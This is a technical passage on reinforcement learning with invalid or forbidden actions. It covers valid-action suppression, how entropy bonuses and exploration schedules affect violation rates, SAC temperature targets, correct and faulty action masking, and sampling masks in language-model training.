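The second environment was Corridor-5 from MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the game NetHack. The agent has 11 actions and earns a reward of 1 for crossing five rooms to reach a staircase. "Open door" is valid only beside a closed, unlocked door. Its probability in those states fell from about 0.09 to below 0.001, whereas agents trained with a true mask kept it between roughly 0.5 and 1. Part of that difference exists before training starts, because a mask that leaves five actions raises each one's starting probability to 0.2.

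These are large drops, but the theorem concerns states that the agent has never visited, and the researchers could record a probability at a ladder only when some agent reached one. Updates at the ladder itself therefore also affected the probabilities, and could have raised or lowered them. Danger is an obvious reason for a decrease. In early experiments by Matthews and colleagues, agents that descended were usually killed quickly and learned to avoid the dungeons, so the researchers gave harder achievements up to eight times the reward of basic ones. Zabounidis and colleagues used this revised scheme, and their masked agents faced the same monsters but still descended readily, so the danger is unlikely to be the main cause of the drops. It can't be the cause in Corridor-5, where opening a door does no harm.

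Unlike Craftax, Corridor-5 by default subtracts 0.01 for an invalid action that takes no game time. A penalty makes the advantage of an invalid action more negative, and κ is proportional to the size of that advantage. Penalizing invalid actions, the usual remedy, therefore also speeds up the suppression of those actions in states where they are valid.

Zabounidis and colleagues also report that unmasked agents chose valid actions on fewer than 15 percent of steps early in training, and they connect this with suppression. The evidence is weak because an agent choosing at random would score about the same. By their count, a typical Craftax state has 5 to 8 valid actions out of 43, so random choices would be valid 12 to 19 percent of the time. The figure does show that unmasked agents wasted most of their early steps.

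### Do real networks meet the assumptions?

The researchers checked alignment by measuring the correlation between a network's internal activations in states where an action was valid and states where it was not. In masked agents, the correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1. In unmasked agents, it started high and fell to about 0.3 for "descend". The theorem uses a slightly different quantity, inner products weighted by c(s), but a high correlation makes it likely that an update in one group of states also affects the other.

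The fall to 0.3 shows that the features change during training, whereas the theorem assumes they stay fixed. As the network learns to tell ladders from corridors, updates in one affect the other less. The logit changes also sum to zero only approximately in practice, because Adam, the optimiser most people use with PPO, rescales the step for each parameter separately.

Other work confirms that updates spread widely in deep networks. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn the value of each action in Atari games and pick the action with the highest value. In one agent, a single update computed from 32 transitions changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of all states. The rate dropped sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear layer, which is the case the theorem covers. A linear analysis may therefore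 understate how far updates spread in a deep network. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same kind of change in policy networks, for states outside the training batch. Neither paper shows that the changes push in one direction, as suppression requires.

Experiments on language models test more directly whether suppressing some outputs also suppresses others. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. The researchers sampled eight answers to each maths question, made one update, and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. For some questions it barely rose, and for others it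 fell. When they set all negative advantages to zero, so that the update no longer pushed down wrong answers, the probability of the correct answers generally rose much more.

The worst-affected questions had wrong answers that were nearly right, such as a correct result in the wrong format. This fits the theory of Deng and colleagues, in which the harm grows with the inner product between the features of right and wrong answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for language models that use search tools. The setting differs from Craftax because the right and wrong answers belong to the same question. However, the experiment isolates the negative updates, which a comparison between masked and unmasked agents does not. The experiment also gives a reason not to remove negative updates altogether, since training without negative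 advantages lowered one model's average score by 1.3 percent.

### Recovery, and what the delay costs

Suppression ends once the agent reaches staircases often enough to learn what "descend" is worth there. This learning is slow because the expected update at the staircase is also multiplied by π(a), the probability of choosing the action. While π(a) is small, the number of updates needed to raise it is roughly proportional to 1/π(a), so an agent that starts at 0.0001 instead of 0.023 needs about 230 times as many updates.

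*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes a further obstacle, which arises even in problems with a single state. When a policy almost always chooses a wrong action, policy gradients can be exponentially slow to move away from it. Lowering the logit of another bad action raises the remaining logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the dominant action gains most and the best action can fall further behind at first. An agent also generates its own training data, so one that never descends collects none from the floor below. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows that when training data depends on the agent's behavior and parameters are shared, learning can reach plateaus on which the agent learns only one thing at a time.

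In Craftax, Zabounidis and colleagues observed an abrupt recovery in an unmasked agent that also trained a feasibility classifier. The agent's probability of choosing "descend" in states where it was valid fell below 0.001 within 100 million frames, then jumped above 0.1 between about 125 and 150 million, while the feature correlation dropped from about 0.75 to 0.3. The classifier may have helped separate the features, so an unmasked agent without one may recover differently.

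By the end of training, the unmasked agents had closed most of the gap with the masked agents. The table gives average returns for three network designs, and the masked agents in it used true masks. The recurrent and hybrid networks have a memory of earlier steps, unlike the simple one. Craftax-Classic is a smaller version of the game with a single floor, so it has no "descend" action.

| Environment | Network | Without a mask | With a true mask |
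|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax | Simple | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| Craftax | Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 |
| Craftax | Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 |
| Craftax-Classic | Simple | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| Craftax-Classic | Recurrent | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Craftax-Classic | Hybrid | 19.2 | 18.9 |

With the hybrid network, the unmasked agents ended 4 percent behind on Craftax, and the masked agents' returns varied by 1.3 between runs, so the lack of a mask mainly delayed learning there. With the simple network, the gap was still 12 percent after a billion frames. On Craftax-Classic the differences were small, and the hybrid network did slightly better without a mask. In Corridor-5, the masked and unmasked agents reached the same return with every network.

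The delay is easiest to see in Corridor-5, where the highest possible return is 1.0. The hybrid agents needed 84 percent of their 200 million frames to reach it without a mask and 63 percent with one, a difference of about 42 million frames. The recurrent agents needed 29 percent without a mask and 16 percent with one. Suppression is not the only possible cause of these gaps, since a mask also saves the agent from wasting steps and leaves it fewer actions to compare. Much of the hybrid agents' training time was unrelated to invalid actions, since they needed most of their frames even with a mask.

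Suppression would do more harm in a shorter training run. At 100 million frames, a tenth of the way through the Craftax runs, the unmasked agents were still choosing "descend" less than once in 100 opportunities.

### The effect on violations in unseen states

The proof does not assume that "descend" is valid at s*, so the same bound applies to any unvisited state whose features align with those of the visited ones, including a new corridor where the action is still invalid. The designer wants suppression there, because the agent avoids the invalid action without having to try it first.

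Sharing features across states can greatly reduce the number of violations needed to suppress a forbidden action. In the earlier two-action example, it took 279 violations in one state to bring the action's probability down to 1 percent. If each of 1,000 corridor states had its own logits, it would take 279,000 violations in total. If all the states had identical features, 279 would be enough, because each violation would lower the action's logit in every state.

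For unsafe actions, this spreading is the only way an unrestricted agent can avoid a hazard it has not yet met. However, it depends on how similar the states' features are, and states with similar features may not be equally dangerous. If a hazardous state looks unlike anything in training, the inner product of its features with those of the visited states is near zero, and the agent gets no protection there. The agent also avoids useful actions in safe states that look like dangerous ones. Disabled actions raise a similar problem. If a robot's motor is broken throughout training and someone repairs it afterwards, the policy may hardly ever use it.

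Positive updates spread in the same way. When "descend" earns a reward at a staircase, the update also raises the action's logit in corridors, where it is still invalid. Unless the network can distinguish the two kinds of state, learning to descend at staircases brings back violations elsewhere.

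## Entropy bonuses and exploration schedules

Without an entropy bonus, the probability of a forbidden action keeps falling throughout training, but more and more slowly. With a bonus, it stops falling at a level that depends on the size of the bonus and on how much worse the forbidden action is than the alternatives. Violation rates in this section measure how often the agent samples a forbidden action.

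### Where the policy comes to rest

The entropy of a policy in one state is H = −Σ π(a) log π(a). It is zero if the agent always picks the same action and log n if it picks uniformly among n. The bonus adds βH to the objective, and its gradient with respect to the logit of action a is −βπ(a)(log π(a) + H). The expected update to that logit, which was π(a)A(a) without the bonus, becomes

π(a) · [A(a) − β(log π(a) + H)].

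For a uniform policy, log π(a) is −log n and H is log n, so the bonus has no effect at the start. Once the policy becomes uneven, the bonus raises the logit of every action whose probability is below e^(−H) and lowers the others.

Training stops changing the policy when the bracket is zero for every action, which means log π(a) = A(a)/β − H. Since A is Q − V, and V and H are the same for all actions in a state,

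π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/β).

*Combining Policy Gradient and Q-Learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) derives this fixed point and interprets the entropy coefficient as a temperature. The policy is nearly uniform at high temperatures and concentrates on the best action at low ones. The derivation covers only states that the agent visits.

Now suppose a state has m valid actions of equal value and k forbidden ones that are each worth Δ less. At rest, each forbidden action is e^(−Δ/β) times as likely as a valid one, so the violation rate is

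k·e^(−Δ/β) / (m + k·e^(−Δ/β)).

With 5 valid actions, 95 forbidden ones and β = 0.01, the violation rate is about 11 percent for a gap of 0.05 and about 87 percent for a gap of 0.01. A uniform policy would have a rate of 95 percent, so training has achieved very little in the second case. The rate exceeds 50 percent when Δ/β is below log(k/m), which is 2.9 here. Having many forbidden actions therefore raises the rate even if each one is unlikely.

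Because Δ/β is in an exponent, small changes to either quantity have large effects. Halving β to 0.005 reduces the 11 percent to 0.09 percent. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves the general version for problems with many states, showing that the loss of value due to the bonus shrinks exponentially in 1/β, at a rate that depends on the problem. Penalties also have a stronger effect than they do without a bonus, because at the resting point a penalty of c multiplies the odds of a violation by e^(−c/β). A penalty of 0.1 would reduce the 87 percent to 0.03 percent, provided the agent still learns the task.

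### Which values count

The Q in the formula is the value under the agent's own policy, including its future mistakes. Suppose each of the 5 valid actions ends the episode with a reward of 1, and each of the 95 invalid ones wastes a step. With γ = 0.99, a wasted step reduces an ideal agent's return by 0.01, which gives the rate of 87 percent. An agent that often wastes steps loses more, because it will probably waste the next one too. If v is its violation rate, the gap in Q between valid and invalid actions is (1 − γ)/(1 − γv). Solving this together with the formula gives a gap of about 0.025 and a violation rate of about 61 percent.

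This calculation applies to PPO, which adds the policy's entropy in the visited states to its objective but leaves future entropy out of an action's value. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns action values from stored experience, includes future entropy. SAC settles on a policy of the same form, but Q then includes the bonuses from later steps, as *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) explains. In the example, choosing randomly among the 95 invalid actions gives an entropy of 4.55 and so a bonus of 0.0455 per step. Over an endless episode these bonuses add up to 4.55, more than the reward of 1 for finishing, so the policy that maximises SAC's objective would almost never finish.

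Normalising the advantages also changes the policy that training converges to. If their standard deviation is σ, the same derivation gives exp(Q/(βσ)), so a nominal β of 0.01 acts like 0.002 when σ is 0.2. The violation rate for a gap of 0.01 would then fall from 87 to 11 percent. Two experiments with the same β can therefore have very different violation rates.

### Constant and decreasing β

With a constant β, the total number of violations grows linearly with training time once the policy has settled. At a rate of 11 percent, 500,000 steps produce about 57,000 violations, and the next 500,000 produce about the same number. Without a bonus, the total in the earlier two-action example grew only logarithmically.

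A short training run may end before the policy settles. With one valid and one forbidden action, a gap of Δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the forbidden action's probability settles at 0.7 percent. Reaching this level at a learning rate of η = 0.01 takes about 150,000 updates by the earlier approximation, p ≈ 1/(2ηΔt), even without the entropy bonus slowing the decline.

The usual alternative is to start with a large β and lower it. If β falls slowly enough for the policy to stay close to its resting point, the formula gives the violation rate at each stage. The table again assumes 5 valid and 95 forbidden actions.

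| β | Violation rate, gap of 0.05 | Violation rate, gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87% | 94% |
| 0.02 | 61% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 87% |
| 0.005 | 0.09% | 72% |
| 0.0025 | below 0.00001% | 26% |
| 0.001 | effectively zero | 0.09% |

For a given gap, most of the drop in violations happens within a narrow range of β. As β falls, actions that do serious damage become rare early, while actions that only waste time remain common until β is very small. If β falls linearly from 0.05 to zero, an agent facing the larger gap commits violations on about 56 percent of training steps, and more than 99 percent of those violations happen before β reaches 0.01. Lowering β can therefore produce a final policy with almost no violations, but the agent still commits many during training.

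### Epsilon-greedy exploration

Agents that learn action values often explore more simply, by picking uniformly from the whole action list with probability ε and otherwise picking the action with the highest estimated value. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe the common practice of starting with a high ε and lowering it.

If k of the n actions are forbidden, the random picks in ε-greedy exploration alone cause violations at a rate of εk/n. With 95 of 100 actions forbidden, this rate is 9.5 percent for ε = 0.1 and 0.95 percent for ε = 0.01. It doesn't depend on how much lower the forbidden actions' values are. A random pick is as likely to choose an action that wrecks the robot as one that does nothing, whereas an entropy bonus makes the worse action much rarer.

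The total is higher if the greedy choice is forbidden. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, studied environments that reject forbidden actions and leave the agent where it was. Q-learning then assigns the rejected action almost the same value as the best one, because taking it delays the agent by only one step. In one test, an agent had to cross a maze with five types of room, each with a different set of 3 working actions out of 15. A standard deep Q-learning agent reached the exit about 20 percent of the time. It usually mastered one type of room and kept repeating forbidden actions in the others.

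The researchers then added a training term that pushes the estimated value of a forbidden action at least 0.1 below those of the allowed ones. With this term, the agent took far fewer forbidden actions and learned to find the exit. Since both agents explored with ε-greedy, much of the first agent's trouble came from its value estimates, which lowering ε would not have fixed.

### Automatic temperature tuning

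SAC can adjust β during training to keep the policy's entropy near a target that the designer sets. It raises β when the entropy is below the target and lowers β when the entropy is above it. The Lagrange multiplier for costs works the same way, but it constrains cost instead of entropy.

The original SAC handled continuous actions, such as motor torques. Christodoulou (2019), in *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings*, adapted it to discrete actions and set the target entropy to 0.98 · log n, which is 98 percent of the maximum for n actions. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) describes this as the typical choice. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, still uses 0.98 as the default weight. Its *DiscreteSACLoss* computes the automatic target from the number of actions in the action space, so n includes forbidden actions.

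Consider a Craftax state in which 6 of the 43 actions are valid. The target is 0.98 · log 43 ≈ 3.69. A policy that used only the valid actions could have an entropy of at most log 6 ≈ 1.79, less than half of the target. If the policy puts a total probability q on the 37 forbidden actions, the highest entropy it can reach is

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) + q log 37 + (1 − q) log 6,

which it gets by spreading probability evenly within each group. This expression first reaches 3.69 at q ≈ 0.71. To meet the target in this state, the agent has to choose a forbidden action at least 71 percent of the time, however well it has learned which actions are valid.

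SAC applies the target to the average entropy over many states, so entropy can fall below the target in some states. It cannot fall far below in many of them, because no state's entropy can exceed log 43 ≈ 3.76, which is only 2 percent above the target. If every state has 6 valid actions, the agent could avoid violations entirely in at most about 4 percent of states, and it would have to act uniformly at random in all the others. The average violation rate is at least 71 percent however the agent distributes its entropy across states, because the expression above is concave in q.

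In this example, any entropy target above 48 percent of the maximum requires violations. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) proposes lowering the target during training, which reduces the required violations once the target is low enough. Another remedy is to compute both the entropy and its target over only the allowed actions, which requires a mask.

The target is demanding even without forbidden actions. With two actions, it makes the agent choose the less likely one about 42 percent of the time. *Target entropy in discrete SAC Implementation*, a user's post on the forum of the software project Ray, describes the effect on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task with two actions. The temperature grew throughout training, and after 40,000 samples the return had fallen back to that of a random policy. With a target of 0.11, the entropy of a policy that picks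 one action 97.5 percent of the time, the agent learned the task quickly. For 43 actions, the same rule would give a target of 0.21, which the agent can meet without any violations.

This is one user's experience with an easy task, and Christodoulou's results are more mixed. His untuned agent beat Rainbow, a strong value-learning agent, on 10 of 20 Atari games with 100,000 training steps each. On 7 of the 20, his agent's average score was below a random player's. Neither experiment counted forbidden actions.

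### The suppression bound with an entropy bonus

More entropy should help with actions that are rarely valid, such as "descend", because the bonus keeps every action possible. Zabounidis and colleagues extend their suppression theorem to this case. They claim that for β > 0, the probability of the suppressed action a at the unvisited state s* converges to a value between

exp(−r_max/(β(1 − γ))) and e^(−K_∞)/n,

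where r_max is the largest reward in one step and K_∞, which they argue is finite, is the total fall in the action's logit at s*.

The lower limit is far too small to be useful. With β = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, it is e^(−10,000), a decimal point followed by more than 4,300 zeros. With the settings for their hybrid network, β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999, it would be e^(−500,000). The limit is so low because it is calculated from the worst possible disadvantage, r_max/(1 − γ), and actual disadvantages are usually much smaller.

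The proof of the lower limit also has a flaw. Zabounidis and colleagues argue that as the probability of a falls at s*, the entropy bonus there grows until it outweighs any disadvantage and stops the suppression. But the training objective averages the bonus only over visited states, and the agent never visits s*, so there is no entropy gradient at s*. The logits there change only because of updates made at other states, as the paper's formula for the suppression rate with a bonus shows.

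The limit can fail. Suppose the agent has visited only one state, where the valid action earns r_max and lets the episode continue, while the forbidden action earns nothing and ends the episode. For small β, the two actions differ in value by about r_max/(1 − γ), so at convergence their logits differ by about r_max/(β(1 − γ)). If the feature vector of s* points in the same direction but is twice as long, the logits at s* differ by twice that amount. The probability of the forbidden action at s* is then roughly the square of the supposed minimum.

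A weaker result still holds without relying on a gradient at s*. In visited states, the update that lowers the forbidden action's probability and the bonus that raises it are both proportional to π(a), and they cancel when the policy reaches its resting point. If training settles there, the updates stop and K_∞ is finite. The action's probability at s* then depends on how the network generalises. If the staircase and the corridor have identical features, "descend" is exactly as likely at the staircase as in the corridor.

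### What it costs to keep rare actions available

Suppose the network cannot yet tell the staircase from the corridor, and the corridor has 6 valid actions and 37 equally bad forbidden ones, including "descend". The agent can then keep "descend" available at the staircase only by sometimes trying it in the corridor.

| Δ/β | Violation rate in the corridor | Probability of "descend" | Average tries at the staircase before the first "descend" |
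|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0% | 0.0011 | 930 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.0000076 | 132,000 |

The violation rate is 37 times the probability of "descend", so reducing violations tenfold makes the discovery take ten times as long. The agent can avoid this trade-off only by learning to distinguish staircases from corridors, and it can hardly learn that from reward before it has tried "descend" at a staircase.

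Lowering the entropy coefficient β early in training reduces violations but can make the agent very unlikely to try actions it will need later. Raising β again restores these actions only slowly, because the bonus's gradient with respect to an action's logit contains the action's probability π(a) as a factor. With β = 0.01 and an entropy of 1.5, the bonus raises the logit of an action with a probability of 0.0001 by only about 0.000008 times the learning rate per update.

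Epsilon-greedy sampling, by contrast, has a probability floor built into the sampling rule, so the floor applies even in states that the agent has never seen. With 43 actions and ε = 0.1, the agent at its first staircase tries "descend" on average at least once in 430 steps, regardless of how training has changed the logits. The same floor causes a violation rate of at least 8.6 percent in states with 6 valid actions.

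The agents that suppressed "descend" in Craftax already had a typical entropy bonus, which suggests that such a bonus offers little protection. Zabounidis and colleagues did not vary β, so their experiments don't show how much a larger bonus would have helped or how many violations it would have caused.

### Sampled and greedy evaluation

After training, the designer can let the agent keep sampling from its policy or make it always take the most probable action (called greedy or deterministic evaluation). The code for discrete SAC in Tianshou, another reinforcement learning library, samples during training and has a setting to choose the action with the highest logit during evaluation.

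At the resting point, greedy selection removes every violation caused by leftover randomness. In the example with 95 forbidden actions, the sampled policy can violate the rules 87 percent of the time while the greedy one never does, because each valid action is still more probable than each forbidden one. A report that the trained agent commits no violations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the agent chose its actions. Zabounidis and colleagues evaluated sampled policies, so their returns include the loss from leftover randomness.

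Greedy selection does not help when the policy prefers the forbidden action. If an unsafe shortcut is worth 0.2 more than the safe route and β is 0.1, the sampled policy takes the shortcut 88 percent of the time and the greedy policy takes it every time. The constrained driving agents described earlier acted deterministically and still exceeded their cost limit.

An agent that always takes its most probable action can get stuck on an invalid one. If the action does nothing and the agent has no memory, it sees the same state again and makes the same choice until the episode ends. An agent that samples its actions would eventually pick something else.

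### Experiments that vary the temperature

Few experiments vary β or the temperature and also measure safety. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) does so most directly, studying how the entropy bonus interacts with a penalty for failure. It uses the SAC form of the objective, which also rewards entropy at future steps.

The theory covers deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions. At any positive temperature, the optimal sampled policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. A large enough penalty can push the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the greedy version of the policy is completely safe.

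They tested this on a small grid with three cliff cells in the bottom row, a target column on the right and a reward of −1 per step. Because the grid is small, they could compute the optimal policies numerically instead of training agents. For a fixed penalty, raising the temperature made the sampled policy less safe, and at high enough temperatures none of the penalties they fixed kept it safe. The penalty needed to keep the greedy policy safe also rose with the temperature. This agrees with the resting-point formula, in which the violation rate depends only on the ratio Δ/β.

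With a sufficient penalty, however, a higher temperature made the greedy policy keep further from the cliff. A safe agent beside the cliff has three usable actions instead of four, so its entropy there is at most log 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of log 4 ≈ 1.39. An agent rewarded for future entropy avoids such places and takes a longer route. PPO's bonus does not create this incentive, because it does not count future entropy in an action's value.

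Massiani and colleagues then trained SAC agents on two simulated continuous-action control tasks. In the first, the agent received more reward for leaning a pendulum towards 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold, and a penalty of 90 for passing 90 degrees. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, with a penalty of 500 for entering an unhealthy state such as a fall. They trained the agents without disturbances, then added random noise to the greedy policy's actions and counted how many of 100 episodes avoided failure.

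Agents trained at higher temperatures tolerated more noise on both tasks. They kept the pendulum closer to upright, and in the hopping task they moved more slowly or, in some cases, stood still. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise against lowering the temperature during training if robustness to noise matters. Their advice concerns the greedy policy after training. They did not count violations during training, when the agent samples its actions and a higher temperature makes unsafe ones more likely.

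## Action masking during sampling and updating

An agent that explores with an entropy bonus or epsilon-greedy sampling will keep choosing forbidden actions some of the time. If the designer can list the allowed actions in each state, an action mask prevents this entirely from the first step of training. The designer must apply the mask both when the agent samples an action and when training updates the policy.

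### One masked step and its update

Masking a policy takes six operations.

1. Compute the set of allowed actions in the current state.
2. Replace the logit of every other action with a very large negative number, such as −10⁸.
3. Apply the softmax to the altered logits.
4. Sample an action from the resulting probabilities.
5. Store the mask along with the state, action and reward.
6. During the update, apply the stored mask again before computing the action's probability.

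Because e^(−10⁸) is too small for a computer to represent, every forbidden action gets a probability of zero. The probabilities of the allowed actions sum to one and keep their original proportions.

Huang and Ontañón show the effect on the gradient with an example of four actions, each with a logit of 1. If the third action is invalid, the mask changes the probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. If the agent then samples the first action and receives a return of 1, the gradient on the logits is as follows.

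| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With a mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The third entry is zero because the network's logit for that action no longer affects the output. If π′ is the masked policy, the expected update to an allowed logit is π′(a)A(a), and the expected update to a forbidden logit is zero.

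This zero gradient removes the direct cause of valid action suppression. Training in the corridor does not change the last layer's weights for "descend", so the action does not become less likely at the staircase. However, Zabounidis and colleagues point out that the network also gets no training signal for telling corridors from staircases.

*Maskable PPO* in SB3 Contrib, an extension of the Stable-Baselines3 library, follows the same procedure. The function that recomputes an action's log-probability and the policy's entropy for the update takes the mask as an input. Users have to call special evaluation functions because the standard ones do not apply the mask.

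### Why the masked gradient is a policy gradient

Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is the policy gradient of the masked policy π′, even though a rule outside the network helps to choose the action. The policy gradient theorem needs action probabilities that are differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, with derivatives of 1 and 0, and so is the softmax that follows. The masked probabilities are therefore differentiable, and the theorem applies to them.

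The proof assumes that the state determines the mask and that the network's parameters do not affect it. A mask may depend on facts outside the ordinary state, such as which roads are closed today, but the proof still works if the list of allowed actions counts as part of the state. The proof doesn't cover a mask computed from the policy's own probabilities, because a tiny change in the parameters can then add or remove an action and make the probabilities jump.

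The proof does not require the mask to be correct. If a faulty mask forbids the best action, the gradient still improves the policy among the remaining actions. The theorem also applies only to the masked policy π′, so it guarantees nothing about the probabilities the same network would produce without the mask.

### Masking the sample but not the update

A common mistake is to apply the mask when sampling but compute the gradient from the unmasked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón call this naive invalid action masking.

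Let P be the total probability that the unmasked policy π puts on the allowed actions in a state. For an allowed action b, π(b) = P · π′(b), and therefore

∇log π(b) = ∇log π′(b) + ∇log P.

The mistake adds ∇log P to the correct gradient. In the four-action example, P is 0.75, and the extra term is +0.083 for each allowed action and −0.25 for the invalid one. These are the differences between the two rows of the table.

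The effect of the extra term depends on whether training multiplies it by the return or by the advantage. With raw returns and no baseline, the expected update to a forbidden logit is −π(f) times the average return of the masked policy, where π(f) is the forbidden action's unmasked probability. The logit therefore falls if the average return is positive and rises if it is negative, regardless of how good or bad the forbidden action is. A negative average, which can happen when every step carries a small penalty, shifts the unmasked policy towards actions that the agent has never tried.

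Training with a baseline uses advantages, which average to zero under π′ in each state if the baseline is accurate there. The expected update to a forbidden logit is then zero, and the allowed logits get the same expected update as with correct masking. If the value estimate in the example is 0.2 too low, the forbidden action's logit falls by 0.05 per update on average, before multiplying by the learning rate. Subtracting a batch's mean advantage does not fix this, since the errors in individual states remain.

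Even a perfect baseline leaves extra noise, because each sampled action still moves the forbidden logit by −π(f) times that action's advantage. The noise on the allowed logits is largest when P is small, meaning the unmasked policy puts most of its probability on forbidden actions. In a network with shared parameters, the noise also affects the policy in other states.

A program can also mix the two sets of probabilities by storing the masked probability at sampling time and recomputing the unmasked one in the update. PPO's ratio between new and old probabilities then starts at P instead of 1. In the four-action example it starts at 0.75, below PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8, so clipping removes the gradient from every sampled action with a negative advantage. For an action with a positive advantage, the ratio must rise further than it should to reach the upper limit of 1.2. If only that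 action's logit changes, its masked probability can rise from 0.33 to 0.5 before clipping takes effect, compared with 0.4 under correct masking.

A programmer can catch both versions of the mistake by checking that the gradient on every forbidden logit is exactly zero.

### Penalties, masks and the faulty update in μRTS

Huang and Ontañón tested correct masking and the faulty update in the same μRTS harvesting experiment they used to test penalties. The agent earned a reward of 1 each time its worker harvested a resource and another 1 when the worker brought it back to the base. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps on one of four map sizes, with four random seeds per setting. The mask applied to the choice of which unit to command and which unit to attack.

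The table gives the average return over the last ten episodes and the number of training steps before the ten-episode average passed 40. The penalty column gives the result for the best of the four penalty sizes, which ranged from 0 to 1.

| Map | Return, best penalty | Return, mask | Return, faulty update | Steps to solve, mask | Steps to solve, faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 59.6 | 43,000 | 59,000 |
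| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 56,000 | 70,000 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 57,000 | 153,000 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 38.5 | 92,000 | 246,000 |

Huang and Ontañón describe the masked agents' training time as very similar across maps, though it roughly doubled from the smallest map to the largest. The number of cells grew 36-fold over the same range.

The masked agents found their first reward after 250 to 400 steps, within the first two or three episodes. On the 10 × 10 map, the penalised agents needed between 7,850 and 17,150 steps. In their text, Huang and Ontañón attribute the slowest of these times, 3.43 percent of training, to the penalty of 0.01, but their results table lists it under the penalty of 1 and gives 1.57 percent for 0.01.

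Slow discovery of rewards does not fully explain why the penalties failed. On the 16 × 16 map, every penalised agent found a reward within about 2,200 steps on average, with more than 99 percent of training left. By the end, most penalised agents on the larger maps had learned not to select invalid units, but they had not learned to harvest and earned almost nothing. Agents with a penalty of 1 on the largest map did even worse, selecting an empty cell about 50 times per episode on average. Four runs would produce that average if one agent selected an empty cell on nearly all 200 steps and the others never did.

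With the faulty update, training took 26 to 35 percent longer on the two smaller maps and about 2.7 times as long on the two larger ones. This fits the analysis above, since a larger map has more empty cells, so P starts lower and the extra noise is greater.

Huang and Ontañón also measured the KL divergence between successive policies, which shows how much one probability distribution differs from another. It was far higher with the faulty update than in any other setting, and they warn that such large policy changes could hurt performance on harder tasks. Part of the difference could be an artefact if the program compares masked old probabilities with unmasked new ones. With a uniform policy and 2 of 576 cells allowed, that comparison would add about 5.7 to the estimate even if the policy had not changed.

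The faulty version did not always produce worse agents. On the smallest map, its agents learned to cross to the other side and harvest additional resources, which is why their return was 59.6. The added noise may have acted as extra exploration. The experiment used only four seeds and one simple task, so it does not establish how often this would happen elsewhere.

### Sampling masks in language-model training

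Reinforcement learning for language models treats each token, a word or part of a word, as an action. Many systems sample only from likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both are mathematically masks, although they exclude tokens because they are unlikely rather than because they break a rule.

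*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's technical report on a language model, describes the same mismatch as in μRTS. DeepSeek-AI trains the model with GRPO, which uses the same kind of probability ratio as PPO. If sampling excludes some tokens but the update doesn't, the two policies have different sets of possible actions. This violates a condition of importance sampling, the technique of reweighting data from one policy to train another, because the sampling policy must give a positive probability to every action the trained policy could choose. DeepSeek-AI's fix, called Keep Sampling Mask, saves the mask for each token and applies it to the current policy during training.

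With top-p at 0.95, the kept tokens have a total probability of at least 0.95, so omitting the mask from the update shifts the ratio for a single token by at most 5 percent. The error matters more when a method multiplies ratios over a whole answer. An average factor of 0.99 per token becomes about 0.00004 over 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek-AI reports that top-p sampling with saved masks kept the model's language consistent during training, but this is an observation, not a measured comparison.

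Huang and Ontañón's proof does not cover top-p masks either, because the policy's own probabilities determine which tokens remain. Saving the mask keeps it constant during the update, but the next round of sampling can produce a different one. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used an earlier form of the idea, taking the top-p mask from a copy of the policy that was refreshed only at intervals.

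Another remedy is to stop truncating. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes replaying the mask as one option, but its experiments sample from the full vocabulary. The measured KL divergence between the sampling and training policies in those experiments was around 0.001. Without truncation, however, the model sometimes samples extremely unlikely tokens, which DeepSeek-AI wanted to keep out of training.

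Grammar masks are closer to the masks in games. A program that needs output in a formal language, such as a data format, can forbid every token that would make valid output impossible. This mask depends only on the text so far, so the proof covers it. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses the masked and renormalised distribution as the policy in reinforcement learning and updates it with rewards for complete outputs.

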